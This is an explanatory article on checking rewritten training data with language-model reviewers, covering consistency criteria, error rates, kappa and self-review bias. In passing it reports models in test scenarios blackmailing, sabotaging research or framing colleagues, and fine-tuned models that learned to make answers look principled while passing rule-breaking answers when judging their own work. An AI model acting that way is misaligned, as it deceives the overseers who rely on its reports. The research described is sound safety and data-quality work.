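# Checking revised training data with a language model: reliability, missed errors, self-review and human spot checks

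## What a revision check does and where it is used

A revision check is a quality-control step for the data used to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model compares a rewritten example answer with the original, and the developer can use its verdict to decide whether the new version enters the training set. Developers train language models partly through fine-tuning, in which they pair prompts with good answers and adjust the model until it is likely to produce similar ones. Often a language model has first rewritten the example answers to make them safer, clearer or closer to a written set of principles. The check is needed because rewriting can also damage an answer, for example by dropping a warning or changing a figure.

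### One answer, from prompt to fine-tuning

Suppose a user asks whether eating less salt would help their father, who takes tablets for high blood pressure. A model drafts a reply, the original answer (invented for illustration):

> Cutting out about a teaspoon of salt a day may lower his blood pressure by around 5 points. Salt substitutes that contain potassium can be dangerous with some blood-pressure tablets, so he should ask his doctor or pharmacist before he switches to one.

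A second model call, the reviser, receives the prompt, this answer and an instruction to make the text warmer and easier to read. It produces the revised answer:

> Eating less salt is a great step! Cutting about a teaspoon a day will lower his blood pressure by around 5 points. He should check with his doctor or pharmacist before switching to a salt substitute.

The new version keeps the number and the recommendation, but it drops the potassium warning, and with it the reason for the recommendation. It also changes "may" to "will". Someone who saw only the new version would probably find nothing wrong with it.

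The reviewer is the model call that sees both versions. It may be the same model as the reviser, in which case it might be lenient towards its own text. The reviewer needs a consistency criterion, a written statement of what a revision must keep and what it may change. For the salt answer, the criterion might allow changes to tone and wording but require the revision to keep every figure, warning and piece of advice, and to state each claim as confidently as before. The revision above fails that criterion, so a competent reviewer returns "inconsistent".

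The gate, usually a few lines of ordinary code, acts on the verdict: it accepts the revised answer, discards the example, sends it back for another rewrite or restores the original. Restoring the original makes sense for the salt answer, whose only fault was a dry tone, but would be a poor choice if the rewrite had been meant to remove something harmful.

Fine-tuning then uses the prompt and whichever answer was kept. The training example does not include the rejected text, the verdict or the reasons for it, so if the reviewer wrongly passes the revised answer, the model learns from it as it would from a good one.

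### Consistent, true, better

A reviewer asked whether a revision is "all right" can easily answer the wrong question, because the phrase could refer to consistency, truth or improvement. The reviewer can mostly judge consistency by comparing two texts, without knowing their subject. Whether the revision is true depends on facts about the world, and whether it is better depends on what the developer wants from it.

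If the original answer instead promised a drop of 50 points, which is false, a revision that kept the 50 would be consistent with it and should pass a consistency check. If the reviser corrected the figure to 5 without noting the change, the revised answer would be true, and therefore better, but inconsistent with the original. The criterion needs to cover this case, or the reviewer will have to guess whether to pass the revision.

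Developers sometimes want a revision to remove true content. The method in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) rewrites training answers to remove claims that the model about to be fine-tuned does not already recall. One human-written answer correctly stated what share of the universe's matter is dark matter. The small base model was asked ten times and answered 27% each time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the rewriter cut the claim and left the rest unchanged. A reviewer told to reject any loss of content would reject the edits this method is meant to make.

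### Where revised answers come from

Much of the current practice comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then told it to criticise and rewrite each reply. In the paper's worked example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first names an app for the job, then revises its answer to advise against doing so because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. Each round of criticism and revision used one of 16 principles, picked at random. The team ran four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, producing more than 730,000 revisions. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions from every round, together with ordinary helpful answers.

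The method fine-tunes on the revisions without first having a model compare each one with the original. The researchers instead judged the revisions in bulk, using scoring models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every round while pure helpfulness scores fell, so whether the revisions counted as better depended on which score was used. On inspection, the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The model also sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, which the researchers addressed by adding worked examples to the prompt. Checking that the revision agrees with the original would not have worked for the wifi answer, because that revision reverses the original on purpose. A useful check for such data has to be narrower, perhaps testing whether the revision keeps the harmless information and still addresses the request.

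Later pipelines include more judging, but mostly of things other than the revision. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model score its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and rewrite it only if some score falls below 3. This avoids needless rewrites, which can make good answers worse. But the scoring happens before the revision, so it cannot detect what the revision lost. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,664 revised answers, and the model's average score for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5.

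The successor method, described in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the larger GPT-4.1 to write the critiques and revisions for a first phase of training. In a second phase, the model practises revising its own drafts, and a judge model rewards it when the revision is better than the draft. The judge now reads both versions, but it decides which one follows the principles better, so a revision that has lost a caveat can still be rewarded.

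*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work at Anthropic that also checks training data against principles. In one dataset, users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. A new instance of Claude reads each conversation along with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrites the response to fit the constitution more closely. For a separate set of synthetic documents, the pipeline adds a filter after the rewrite that scores each document for consistency with the constitution, without considering the draft.

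Rewording is also common in pretraining data, the mostly web text from which a model first learns language. The output is too large for anyone to read. About 10 trillion of the tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) are synthetic, a category that includes more than reworded text. Faithfulness is a more natural requirement here, because the aim is usually to tidy a page and keep its content, but rewriters often fail to meet it. *RePro* (2025) compares several rewriters on a web page of five facts about Gallipoli, and some added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. RePro trains the rewriter itself to avoid this, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source.

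One of the rewriters that RePro criticises comes from *Recycling the Web* (2025), which acknowledges a risk of invented content but reports an overall benefit. Adding its rewritten text to the training mix raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 0.361 to 0.406. This gain is compatible with RePro's criticism, because a benchmark average can rise even when some rewritten pages contain facts that their sources don't.

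*DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the check in the salt example. Its pipeline cleans web text in chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. A small model rewrites a chunk, and a much larger one compares the text before and after, looking for leftover noise, invented facts and lost information. If the rewrite fails, the larger model writes a corrective instruction and the small one tries again, up to five times. After repeated failures, the pipeline drops that rewriting step for the chunk and returns to the earlier text. The check helps build about 300,000 training examples for a planner, a model that decides how to treat each chunk. When the planner is applied to the pretraining corpus itself, the rewritten chunks go back into their documents without this check.

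### Four outcomes and three rates

A gate that accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose careful human readers would call 30 of 1,000 revised answers bad, and the reviewer's verdicts fall as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Good revisions (970) | Bad revisions (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 950 enter training, rightly | 12 enter training, wrongly |
| Gate rejects | 20 lost without cause | 18 stopped |

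The catch rate is the share of bad revisions that the reviewer rejects, here 18 of 30, or 60%. The false-rejection rate is the share of good revisions that it rejects, here 20 of 970, or about 2%. The residual error rate is the share of bad revisions among those it accepts, here 12 of 962, or 1.2%, down from 3% without a check.

The residual error rate, which measures the errors left in the training data after review, depends as much on the reviser as on the reviewer. Catching 60% of errors may be enough if the reviser makes few of them, but it is far too low if the reviser is careless. A reviewer's catch rate alone therefore can't establish that a dataset is fit for training.

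Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) audits a check that accepted or rejected revisions two models made to their own writing, using a separate model's scores as the standard. For the smaller model, the check accepted 33 revisions that lowered the score and rejected 132 that would have raised it. For the larger model, it accepted 17 and rejected 143 such revisions. The check did better than chance, and most of its mistakes were rejections of better revisions. It judged quality, and the revisions were meant to improve answers at the time of use, not to become training data.

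Rejecting good examples can make training data less useful. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that relaxing a rule that all tests must pass, or letting a language model make a softer judgement, recovered useful code solutions and raised later performance by 2 to 4 points. For revised answers, the harm depends on what the check does after a rejection. If it restores a sound original, a false rejection loses only the improvement. If it discards the example, the dataset shrinks, perhaps unevenly, since long or intricate answers give a reviewer more to object to.

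### Why raw agreement flatters a reviewer

Developers commonly test a reviewer by having people label a sample and counting how often the reviewer agrees with them. A high agreement rate can be misleading. In the table, the reviewer agrees on 968 of 1,000 answers, or 96.8%, but a reviewer that accepted every answer unread would agree on 970.

When nearly all revisions are good, two raters who mostly say "good" will agree most of the time whatever they have or haven't noticed. Kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if the two raters gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. Then

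κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

People accept 97% of the answers in the example and the reviewer accepts 96.2%, so by chance they would both accept 0.97 × 0.962 of the answers and both reject 0.03 × 0.038. These add up to p_e = 0.934, so κ = (0.968 − 0.934) / (1 − 0.934), or about 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the reviewer that accepts everything, p_e equals p_o and kappa is zero.

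Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can change how a published figure looks. Bell and colleagues compared their judge model with people on whether answers violated a principle and found 89% agreement for one set of principles and 81% for the other. If the people and the judge had each flagged a tenth of the answers, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and the kappas would be about 0.39 and slightly below zero. If each had flagged half, the kappas would be 0.78 and 0.62. Without the flagging rates, readers cannot tell from the agreement figures whether the judge is useful. Kappa also treats missed errors and false rejections alike, so it should be reported alongside the catch rate and the false-rejection rate, not in place of them.

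### What gets through gets learned

Changing the answers in training data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Fine-tuning on the dilemma-advice data cut the rate of such misconduct to about 1%. Without the step in which Claude rewrites the responses, the rate was 19%. Selection alone had done much less in an earlier experiment, where training on about 10,000 transcripts, filtered so that the assistant never misbehaved, cut the rate only from 22% to 15%.

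This result is the best available argument for revising training answers, and also a reason to worry about revising them badly. The experiment measured the benefit of good rewrites and did not deliberately add bad ones, so the harm is an inference. But if a consistent improvement across a few million tokens can change a model's behavior that much, a consistent fault might too. A dozen unrelated errors in a thousand answers would probably do little, but a dozen dropped warnings, all in medical answers, seem more likely to teach the model to omit them.

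How much a filter helps also depends on the data. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on every recorded attempt at a set of computer tasks with training only on the attempts that a verifier passed. On one set, the scores were nearly equal, at 56.0 without the filter and 56.4 with it. On a harder set, filtering removed half the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. That gain of 2.2 points is about the size of the margins on the two scores, which are 2.1 and 2.7.

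Errors that a check misses can also make later checking harder. When Bell and colleagues put their fine-tuned models back into the loop of scoring and rewriting, quality could fall below that of an ordinary model in the same loop. One explanation they offer is that the models had learned to make answers look principled, even mentioning the principles by name, and then passed answers that broke those principles when scoring their own work.

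## Writing the consistency criterion and setting up the reviewer

If the criterion is only that the revised answer must "mean the same" as the original, the reviewer has to decide whether "approximately 20%" means the same as "20%". The criterion should include rules for such cases.

### The evidence test

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewording a scientific claim changes how models judge the evidence for it. When it was unclear whether a rewording had kept the claim's meaning, human annotators were told to imagine checking both versions against a table or figure, and to ask whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. If such evidence could exist, the meaning had changed.

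Changing "20% better" to "25% better" fails this test. Changing it to "20.0001% better" also fails, because a result of exactly 20% would support only the original. "Approximately 20% better" fails because it allows a wider range of results. "Our fantastic method is 20% better" passes, because no evidence could distinguish a fantastic method from an ordinary one.

The test is whether the original and the revision entail each other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the original does not entail the revision, the reviser has added or strengthened something, and if the revision does not entail the original, the reviser has dropped or weakened something. The salt revision in the previous section fails both ways. If a patient's blood pressure stayed the same, "may lower" could still be true but "will lower" would be false, so the reviser strengthened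 that claim. The revision could also be true if potassium substitutes were harmless, but the original could not, so the reviser dropped the warning.

This test is not enough for hedged claims or advice. In one of their examples, Wu and colleagues treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same factual claim with a shift of tone. But a table in which the method wins on four datasets out of five would refute the first and could support the second, so the example fails the test it is meant to illustrate. A developer who borrows the guidelines should write a separate rule for words of certainty and frequency. Evidence doesn't support or refute advice in the same way, so it works better to ask whether someone who followed one version would do anything different from someone who followed the other.

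People apply even a written test unevenly. Four researchers in language processing made 391 judgements on 282 of the rewritten claims, and found the meaning preserved 81.8% of the time, although the rewriting model had been told not to alter the facts. Where two people judged the same claim, they agreed 78.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the large majority of "preserved" labels, and a measure less sensitive to such imbalance gives 0.71. But some of the disagreement is real, since one annotator saw a changed meaning in 4.7% of their judgements and another in 32.7%. If only one person labels the pairs used to test a reviewer, the result will depend heavily on how strict that person is.

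### What a revision may change

Applied strictly, the evidence test would reject nearly every revision made for safety. Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. The original answer (invented) says to open a window, wear gloves, spray on diluted bleach, add vinegar to make it stronger, leave it for ten minutes and rinse. Bleach and vinegar together give off toxic chlorine gas, so the revision should remove the vinegar and keep everything else. A usable criterion says so:

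> The revision must remove the instruction to add vinegar. It may add a sentence warning against mixing bleach with other cleaners, and it may change tone and wording. It must keep the open window, the gloves, the dilution, the ten minutes and the rinse.

This criterion separates the good revision from three bad ones: a refusal to discuss bleach, a version that drops both the vinegar and the ten minutes, and a version that keeps the vinegar and adds a warning. If a reviewer is asked only whether the two answers mean the same thing, it should say "no" to all four revisions, including the good one.

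Nobody can write such a list by hand for 100,000 answers, but a developer can write one for each principle and show the reviewer the instruction that the reviser was following. There is some evidence that this helps. *-PLUIE* (Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people's preferences between automatic revisions of paragraphs from scientific papers. Kappa with the human preferences was 0.32 when the judge was asked whether the revision followed its instruction, and 0.15 or 0.17, depending on the judge model, when it was asked whether the two texts meant the same. On translations of network rules, where the meaning should not change at all, the general question about meaning did slightly better than the tailored one. Tailoring the question seems to help where the text is supposed to change, as it is in alignment data.

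The verifier prompt in DataOrchestra, the web-cleaning pipeline from the previous section, also lists permitted changes. Huang and colleagues let the reviser delete menus, advertisements and cookie banners, and add explanations that follow from the text. It must not replace exact figures with a summary or turn the text into a commentary on itself.

A criterion can also be too protective. Huang and colleagues tried a larger version of the planner that writes the rewriting instructions, and models trained on the resulting data averaged 39.4 on their benchmarks, against 40.0 with the smaller planner. They suspect that the larger planner's instructions put too much emphasis on preserving everything, which made the rewrites trivial. The difference is small, but a developer can check for the same problem by counting the accepted revisions that barely differ from their originals.

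The criterion should also say what to do in doubtful cases. Huang and colleagues tell the model that checks line deletions to lean towards keeping the deletion when it is unsure. That is reasonable for web pages full of clutter, but for medical answers the model should lean towards rejecting the deletion.

### Yes or no, a score or a checklist

The gate has to pass or reject each revision, so a developer who asks for a score must also choose a threshold, and needs labelled examples to choose it well. It isn't clear that scores are worth this effort. In the 2026 comparison by Lemesle and colleagues, ratings on a five-point scale agreed with human judgments better than direct choices between two candidates did on network translations (kappa of 0.41 to 0.44, against 0.20), but worse on scientific revisions (0.19 to 0.21, against 0.24 to 0.30).

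Yes-or-no verdicts can look more consistent than they are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave judge models the same items under several wordings of the same question. Yes-or-no verdicts matched across wordings more often than scores did (overlap of 0.32 against 0.14), but they were less consistent after correction for chance (kappa of 0.21 against 0.28). The yes-or-no questions covered different things from the scored ones, so these differences may not be due to format alone.

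A checklist splits the verdict into several yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it passes all of them. This makes a rejection easier to act on, because the developer can see whether the fault was a lost warning or an invented figure. Some reviewers also list the facts in the original before checking them one by one. However, a checklist rejects more good revisions by mistake. If each question wrongly rejects 2% of good revisions, and the mistakes are independent, three questions reject 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Eleven questions, as one legal-case dataset uses, would reject about 20%. Huang and colleagues use three questions but do not report how well a single question would have worked, so the case for a checklist rests more on convenience than on measured accuracy.

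### Reading the probability of "yes"

There is a way to get a score from a yes-or-no question. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. ParaPLUIE, a measure that Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, reads two of these probabilities directly. With S as the original sentence and H as the candidate paraphrase,

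score(S, H) = log [ p(yes | prompt containing S and H) / p(no | prompt containing S and H) ].

A score of zero means the model assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no". If it assigns 0.8 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", the score is log 8, or about 2.1.

The developer can then adjust the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is. In the 2026 study, one judge model (the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4) screened network-rule translations, 60% of which people had rated acceptable. With the threshold at zero, it accepted 63% of the good translations, and 12% of everything it accepted was bad. Lowering the threshold to −3.43 raised the share of good translations accepted to 87%, but also raised the share of bad ones among those accepted to 17%. The same trade-off applies when screening training data, and the developer needs a sample labelled by people to find a suitable threshold.

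The method is also fast, because the model doesn't have to write anything. On French sentence pairs, reading the probabilities took 3.5 minutes, while generating yes-or-no answers took 23, with nearly equal accuracy (75% and 74%). The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Older similarity measures, which count shared words or compare numerical representations of them, need even less computation but are no substitute for the reviewer. Each French pair differed by one substituted word, sometimes a synonym and sometimes a word that only looked similar. For five such measures, the threshold with the best F1 score (a common summary of precision and recall) accepted every pair, although only a third were paraphrases.

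### Reasoning, examples, labels and order

The 2025 study also compared three ways of asking the question: directly, after the model had written out an answer, and directly with worked examples. The table gives the average score for pairs that people judged not to be paraphrases. A good reviewer would score these pairs below zero.

| Source of the pairs | Direct question | Reasoning first | Worked examples |
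|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences | 4.41 | −2.61 | −4.89 |
| Sentences with swapped words | 12.80 | 6.96 | −3.82 |
| Older paraphrasing software | −3.56 | −9.86 | −10.48 |
| Written by hand to be tricky | −10.10 | −11.94 | −12.79 |
| Written by language models | 16.44 | 10.91 | 4.05 |

Asking the judge to reason first and giving it worked examples both made it stricter. The last row matters most for revised training data, because a language model writes the revisions. In that row, even the best prompt left the average score on the wrong side of zero. An average of 16.44 corresponds to odds of about 14 million to one in favour of "yes", so the scores are useful for ranking pairs but shouldn't be read as calibrated confidence.

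The stricter judge also gave true paraphrases lower scores, so it was not necessarily better at telling them from non-paraphrases. On the model-written pairs, the gap between the average scores of paraphrases and non-paraphrases stayed near 0.7 standard deviations under all three prompts. On the swapped-word pairs, worked examples widened the gap from about 0.9 to 1.4. The examples therefore helped the judge distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases when words were swapped, but on model-written text they mostly moved its threshold. The judge, Mistral 7B, was one of the two models that wrote the pairs in the last row. It is small by current standards, so a stronger reviewer may do better.

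Lemesle and colleagues chose many of their worked examples from pairs that the direct question had misclassified, with errors in both directions, and three experts labelled them. This practice is worth copying because examples that are all easy, or all acceptable, don't show the reviewer where the boundary lies.

Less is known about how to label and order the two texts. Wu and colleagues showed their annotators both versions side by side, with the changed words highlighted, but did not tell them which kind of rewrite it was. A developer can similarly label the texts A and B for a model and leave out who wrote them. But applying a criterion that allows some deletions and no additions requires knowing which text came first. One solution is to ask the model what each text contains that the other lacks, then apply the rules with ordinary code. Huang and colleagues instead label the texts "before"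 and "after" and attribute the second to a cleaning specialist. That wording might make a reviewer more likely to accept the revision, though they do not test this.

Subasic and colleagues cite earlier work on position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. An easy way to check whether this bias also affects judgements of sameness is to run a few hundred pairs in both orders and count the verdicts that change. If many do, the gate can require a pass in both orders.

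### How far rewording the prompt moves the verdict

Subasic and colleagues took established judging prompts and had a model write four rewordings of each. Human raters confirmed that the versions set essentially the same task. The team then compared five judge models' verdicts across the wordings on 12 datasets.

Repeating one prompt unchanged gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording it cut kappa to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the average across the judging tasks in its table is 0.40. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80. The effect varied widely by task. Of the two tasks closest to a revision check, judging whether an answer follows from given evidence had an average kappa of 0.69, and judging how much content two texts share had an average of 0.39. Agreement was generally higher on factual questions than on matters of taste, which is another reason to write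 a criterion in terms of figures, warnings and steps. The five judges are older than today's leading models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Searching for the best wording would probably not help much. On the three datasets with public human ratings, no wording was consistently best, and the best prompt correlated with those ratings only slightly better than the default did. The wordings were about equally good on average but disagreed about individual items, so some of a gate's rejections depend on an arbitrary choice of wording.

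The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, also affects reliability. With one fixed prompt, raising it from almost zero to 0.7 reduced kappa from 0.89 to 0.39, so a reviewer should normally run at a temperature near zero.

One remedy is to vote across wordings. When Subasic and colleagues accepted a verdict only if more than half of five wordings agreed on it, the correlation with human scores on one dataset was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a plain average. However, this rule leaves out items where no verdict had a majority. When the team used the average for those items, the correlation was still 0.61 on that dataset but fell slightly below that of plain averaging on the other two. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from setting aside contested items, which a gate can send to people. The team didn't test whether asking the same question five times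 would have worked as well.

For yes-or-no questions, the default wording matched the majority in 94.7% of cases, and Subasic and colleagues conclude that voting adds little there. Voting may matter more in a revision check. If only 3% of revisions are bad, the roughly 5% of items where the default wording and the majority disagree could include all of them.

### A reviewer tuned on forty labels

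In *OAT-Rephrase*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a complete gate for revised training data. They used a language model to rephrase the examples in five classification datasets to suit a memory-saving fine-tuning method. OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each rephrased example with its original and answered "same" or "not the same". If it answered "not the same", the gate restored the original.

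The group tuned the reviewer's prompt against 40 pairs that people had labelled. Once the reviewer matched at least 90% of the labels, the group stopped changing the prompt. Until then, they added more detailed requirements and more worked examples, up to 20 for one dataset, and tested it again.

Forty labels are too few to establish 90% accuracy. If the reviewer matches 36 of 40, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 77% to 96%. That range is optimistic, because the same pairs appear to have been used for both tuning and testing, and a prompt revised until it passes a particular test tends to do worse on new items.

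Overall accuracy also doesn't show the catch rate, the share of bad pairs the reviewer flags. Long and colleagues do not say how many of the 40 pairs were bad. If four were bad, a reviewer that always answered "same" would score 90% and catch none of them. If ten were bad, a reviewer could score 90% while missing four of them, a catch rate of 60%. The prompt may make the reviewer more likely to answer "same", since it introduces its worked examples as correct rephrasings and contains no bad ones.

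The tuned reviewers accepted between 96.2% and 100% of the rewrites. Long and colleagues call this figure the rewriter's accuracy, but a high acceptance rate could equally come from a lenient reviewer. If the reviewer never rejects a good rewrite, a 3.8% rejection rate could mean that the rewriter spoils about 4% of items and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those, or that the rewriter spoils 19% and the reviewer catches one in five.

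The criterion also misses rewrites that give away the answer. One of the datasets asks which of two statements is the cause or effect of a given event, and the reviewer had to decide whether the correct choice stayed the same. An early version of its prompt accepts "contact information" for "phone number", which fails the evidence test but is harmless here because the answer doesn't depend on it. While developing the rewriter, the group found a more serious fault: it often included the correct answer in the rephrased text. Such a rewrite would still meet the criterion because the correct choice stays the same, but it spoils the exercise. The group dealt with this by reading examples themselves and then changing the rewriter's prompt.

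Fine-tuning results do not independently show that the accepted data were sound. The rephrased data raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points with the method they were written for. With LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a small set of added parameters, the change ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4. These are single runs, and the losses may be unrelated to changes in meaning.

### A reviewer with three questions

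DataOrchestra's verifier checks separately for lost content, false or invented information, and leftover clutter. After a sentence or two of reasoning, it scores each check 0 or 1, and a rewrite must score 1 on all three. A separate rule in ordinary code drops any rewriting step that leaves the text more than 98% identical, measured by character edits.

The first two questions correspond to the two directions of entailment, except that the second also allows additions supported by uncontroversial background knowledge. The third concerns whether the rewrite achieved its purpose, not consistency. Keeping it separate is sensible, because in a single overall score a thorough clean-up might offset a lost fact.

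Huang and colleagues had people review a sample of the verdicts and found over 83% agreement. They do not give the sample size; if it was 100 verdicts, the 95% interval would be roughly 74% to 89%. The figure also covers a second verifier, which checks deleted lines, and isn't broken down by question, so it doesn't show how often the pipeline catches lost content. They list a temperature of 0.7 for the verifying model. Given what Subasic and colleagues found at that temperature, some verdicts might change if the check were repeated.

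### What to do after a rejection

The simplest action is to discard the example, but this also changes the mix of the data. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated 31,777 question-answer pairs from German statutes. A reviewer model checked that each question could be answered from the statute, that the statute fully supported the answer and that the pair wasn't redundant, and it kept 23,905 pairs. It mainly rejected questions from the two easier levels and kept all 441 of the hardest, which combine several provisions. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer removes repetition and keeps the rare, valuable cases. It could also mean that the reviewer couldn't find faults in the hardest answers, and we can't tell which from the acceptance counts.

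Restoring the original preserves the mix and suits tasks like Long and colleagues', but it would also bring back the mention of vinegar in the answer about mould.

Rewriting with feedback lets the reviser try again. In DataOrchestra, the verifier's corrective instruction may name the faulty part but must not supply the corrected text. This keeps the verifier from adding its own unchecked wording.

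A retry loop needs a firm rule for what to do when the attempts run out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, merged low-rated training examples into new ones, with checks for missing information, unclear questions and indirect answers. Each stage allowed three candidates. If none passed, the pipeline kept the one with the fewest failures, so the checks guided the rewriting but the pipeline never rejected an example outright. Yang and colleagues then read 30 of the 54,888 results against their sources. They judged 18 answers faithful, and only 14 of the 30 results met all five criteria. Models trained on the data still scored higher on average than models trained on the low-rated examples, so benchmark gains would not have revealed the problem. The failure rate may not carry over to revising a single answer, which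 is easier than merging several sources.

### Why retries let bad revisions through

Every retry also gives the reviewer another chance to miss a bad revision. Suppose the reviser can't produce a good version of some item, and the reviewer independently catches each bad draft with probability 0.6. With three attempts, the probability that a bad draft passes is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

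| Catch rate per draft | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 23% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 revisions, 30 were bad and 12 of them got through. If all 30 were hopeless items of this kind, 23 or 24 would get through within three attempts.

The calculation treats all such items as equally easy to catch. In practice a reviewer will spot some faults nearly every time and others almost never, and retries make little difference at either extreme. For a given average catch rate, the figures in the table are therefore upper limits. Feedback may also turn a bad draft into a good one, or it may only teach the reviser to word the same fault in a way that the reviewer accepts.

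A developer can limit the damage by allowing one retry instead of four, and by using a differently worded prompt to confirm anything that passes late. Recording the attempt on which each example passed also helps, because people can then read more of the late ones. Falling back on the original or discarding the item protects the data only when the reviewer rejects every attempt. With five attempts and a catch rate of 60%, that would happen to about 8% of the items that the model never revises correctly.

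## Whether a model can judge its own paraphrases

The retry calculation in the previous section used the same catch rate for every draft. That rate may be lower when the same model revises and reviews the text. Some developers use this arrangement, including the makers of a legal-case dataset discussed later. A model might pass its own bad revision for three separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

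A model reviewing its own paraphrases may favour text in its own style, a tendency called self-preference. The revised salt answer, with its cheerful opening and its "will lower", reads like something the reviewer would have written, so the reviewer may be more likely to accept it. The remedy would be to use a reviewer with a different style or to disguise who wrote the text.

A model may also review its paraphrase leniently because the text appears in the conversation as its own previous message, as it does when the developer asks "is this consistent with the original?" straight after the rewrite. This leniency is called self-attribution bias. Checking in a new conversation should remove this cause, even with the same model.

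The model may also repeat the misreading that caused the error. Perhaps the reviser dropped the mention of potassium because it took "salt substitutes that contain potassium" as a wordy way of saying "salt substitutes". A new call to the same model would probably read the phrase the same way and find nothing missing, even if the revision's authorship were hidden. The check needs a person or model that reads the original differently, or an explicit instruction to look for the named ingredient.

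### Comparing a judge with a gold standard

Most research on this subject concerns self-preference, and most of that research asks a model to choose the better of two answers, one of which it wrote. A judge that keeps choosing its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by comparing each judge's choices with "gold judgments", the majority vote of three other models.

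In their model, a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). Here δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The measure of self-preference is the average gap:

score = average over questions of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

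A judge's bias toward its own answers is measured as the share of comparisons it awards to them, minus the share that the gold judges award to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B's. The gold judges gave them 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Qwen looks biased only when compared with Llama, which judged the same pairs and gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

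Chen, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on 500 general requests from the AlpacaEval test set. The model with half a billion parameters scored 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion version scored 2.1. The researchers conclude that developers should use larger models as judges.

The small scores need some caution because the gold standard consists of models' judgments. On 100 of the comparisons, people agreed with it 74% of the time, a kappa of about 0.43 based on how often each side chose each model. A difference of two points could easily come from errors in the gold judgments.

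The large score could arise without any favouritism. Suppose the gold judges gave the smallest model 8% of the wins, which would be unsurprising against an opponent 140 times its size. If the small model couldn't tell good answers from bad and picked at random, it would give itself 50% of the wins, and its score would be 42 points.

### Better answers, or worse judges?

One argument in defence of self-review is that models often favour their own answers because those answers are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the strongest Llama model. On facts and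 code, the strongest models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

This is reassuring about the average verdict, but the same study is much less reassuring about the cases a revision check exists to catch, in which the model got something wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often.

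Even that doesn't establish favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than some reference answer, and found other models whose answers were also worse than that reference. The judge then compared those answers with the reference too. If s is the probability that the judge votes against the reference, the evidence of favouritism is

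excess = s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer).

The group applied this to several sets of data, including the one Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. The table gives the AlpacaEval results for the Qwen2.5 models.

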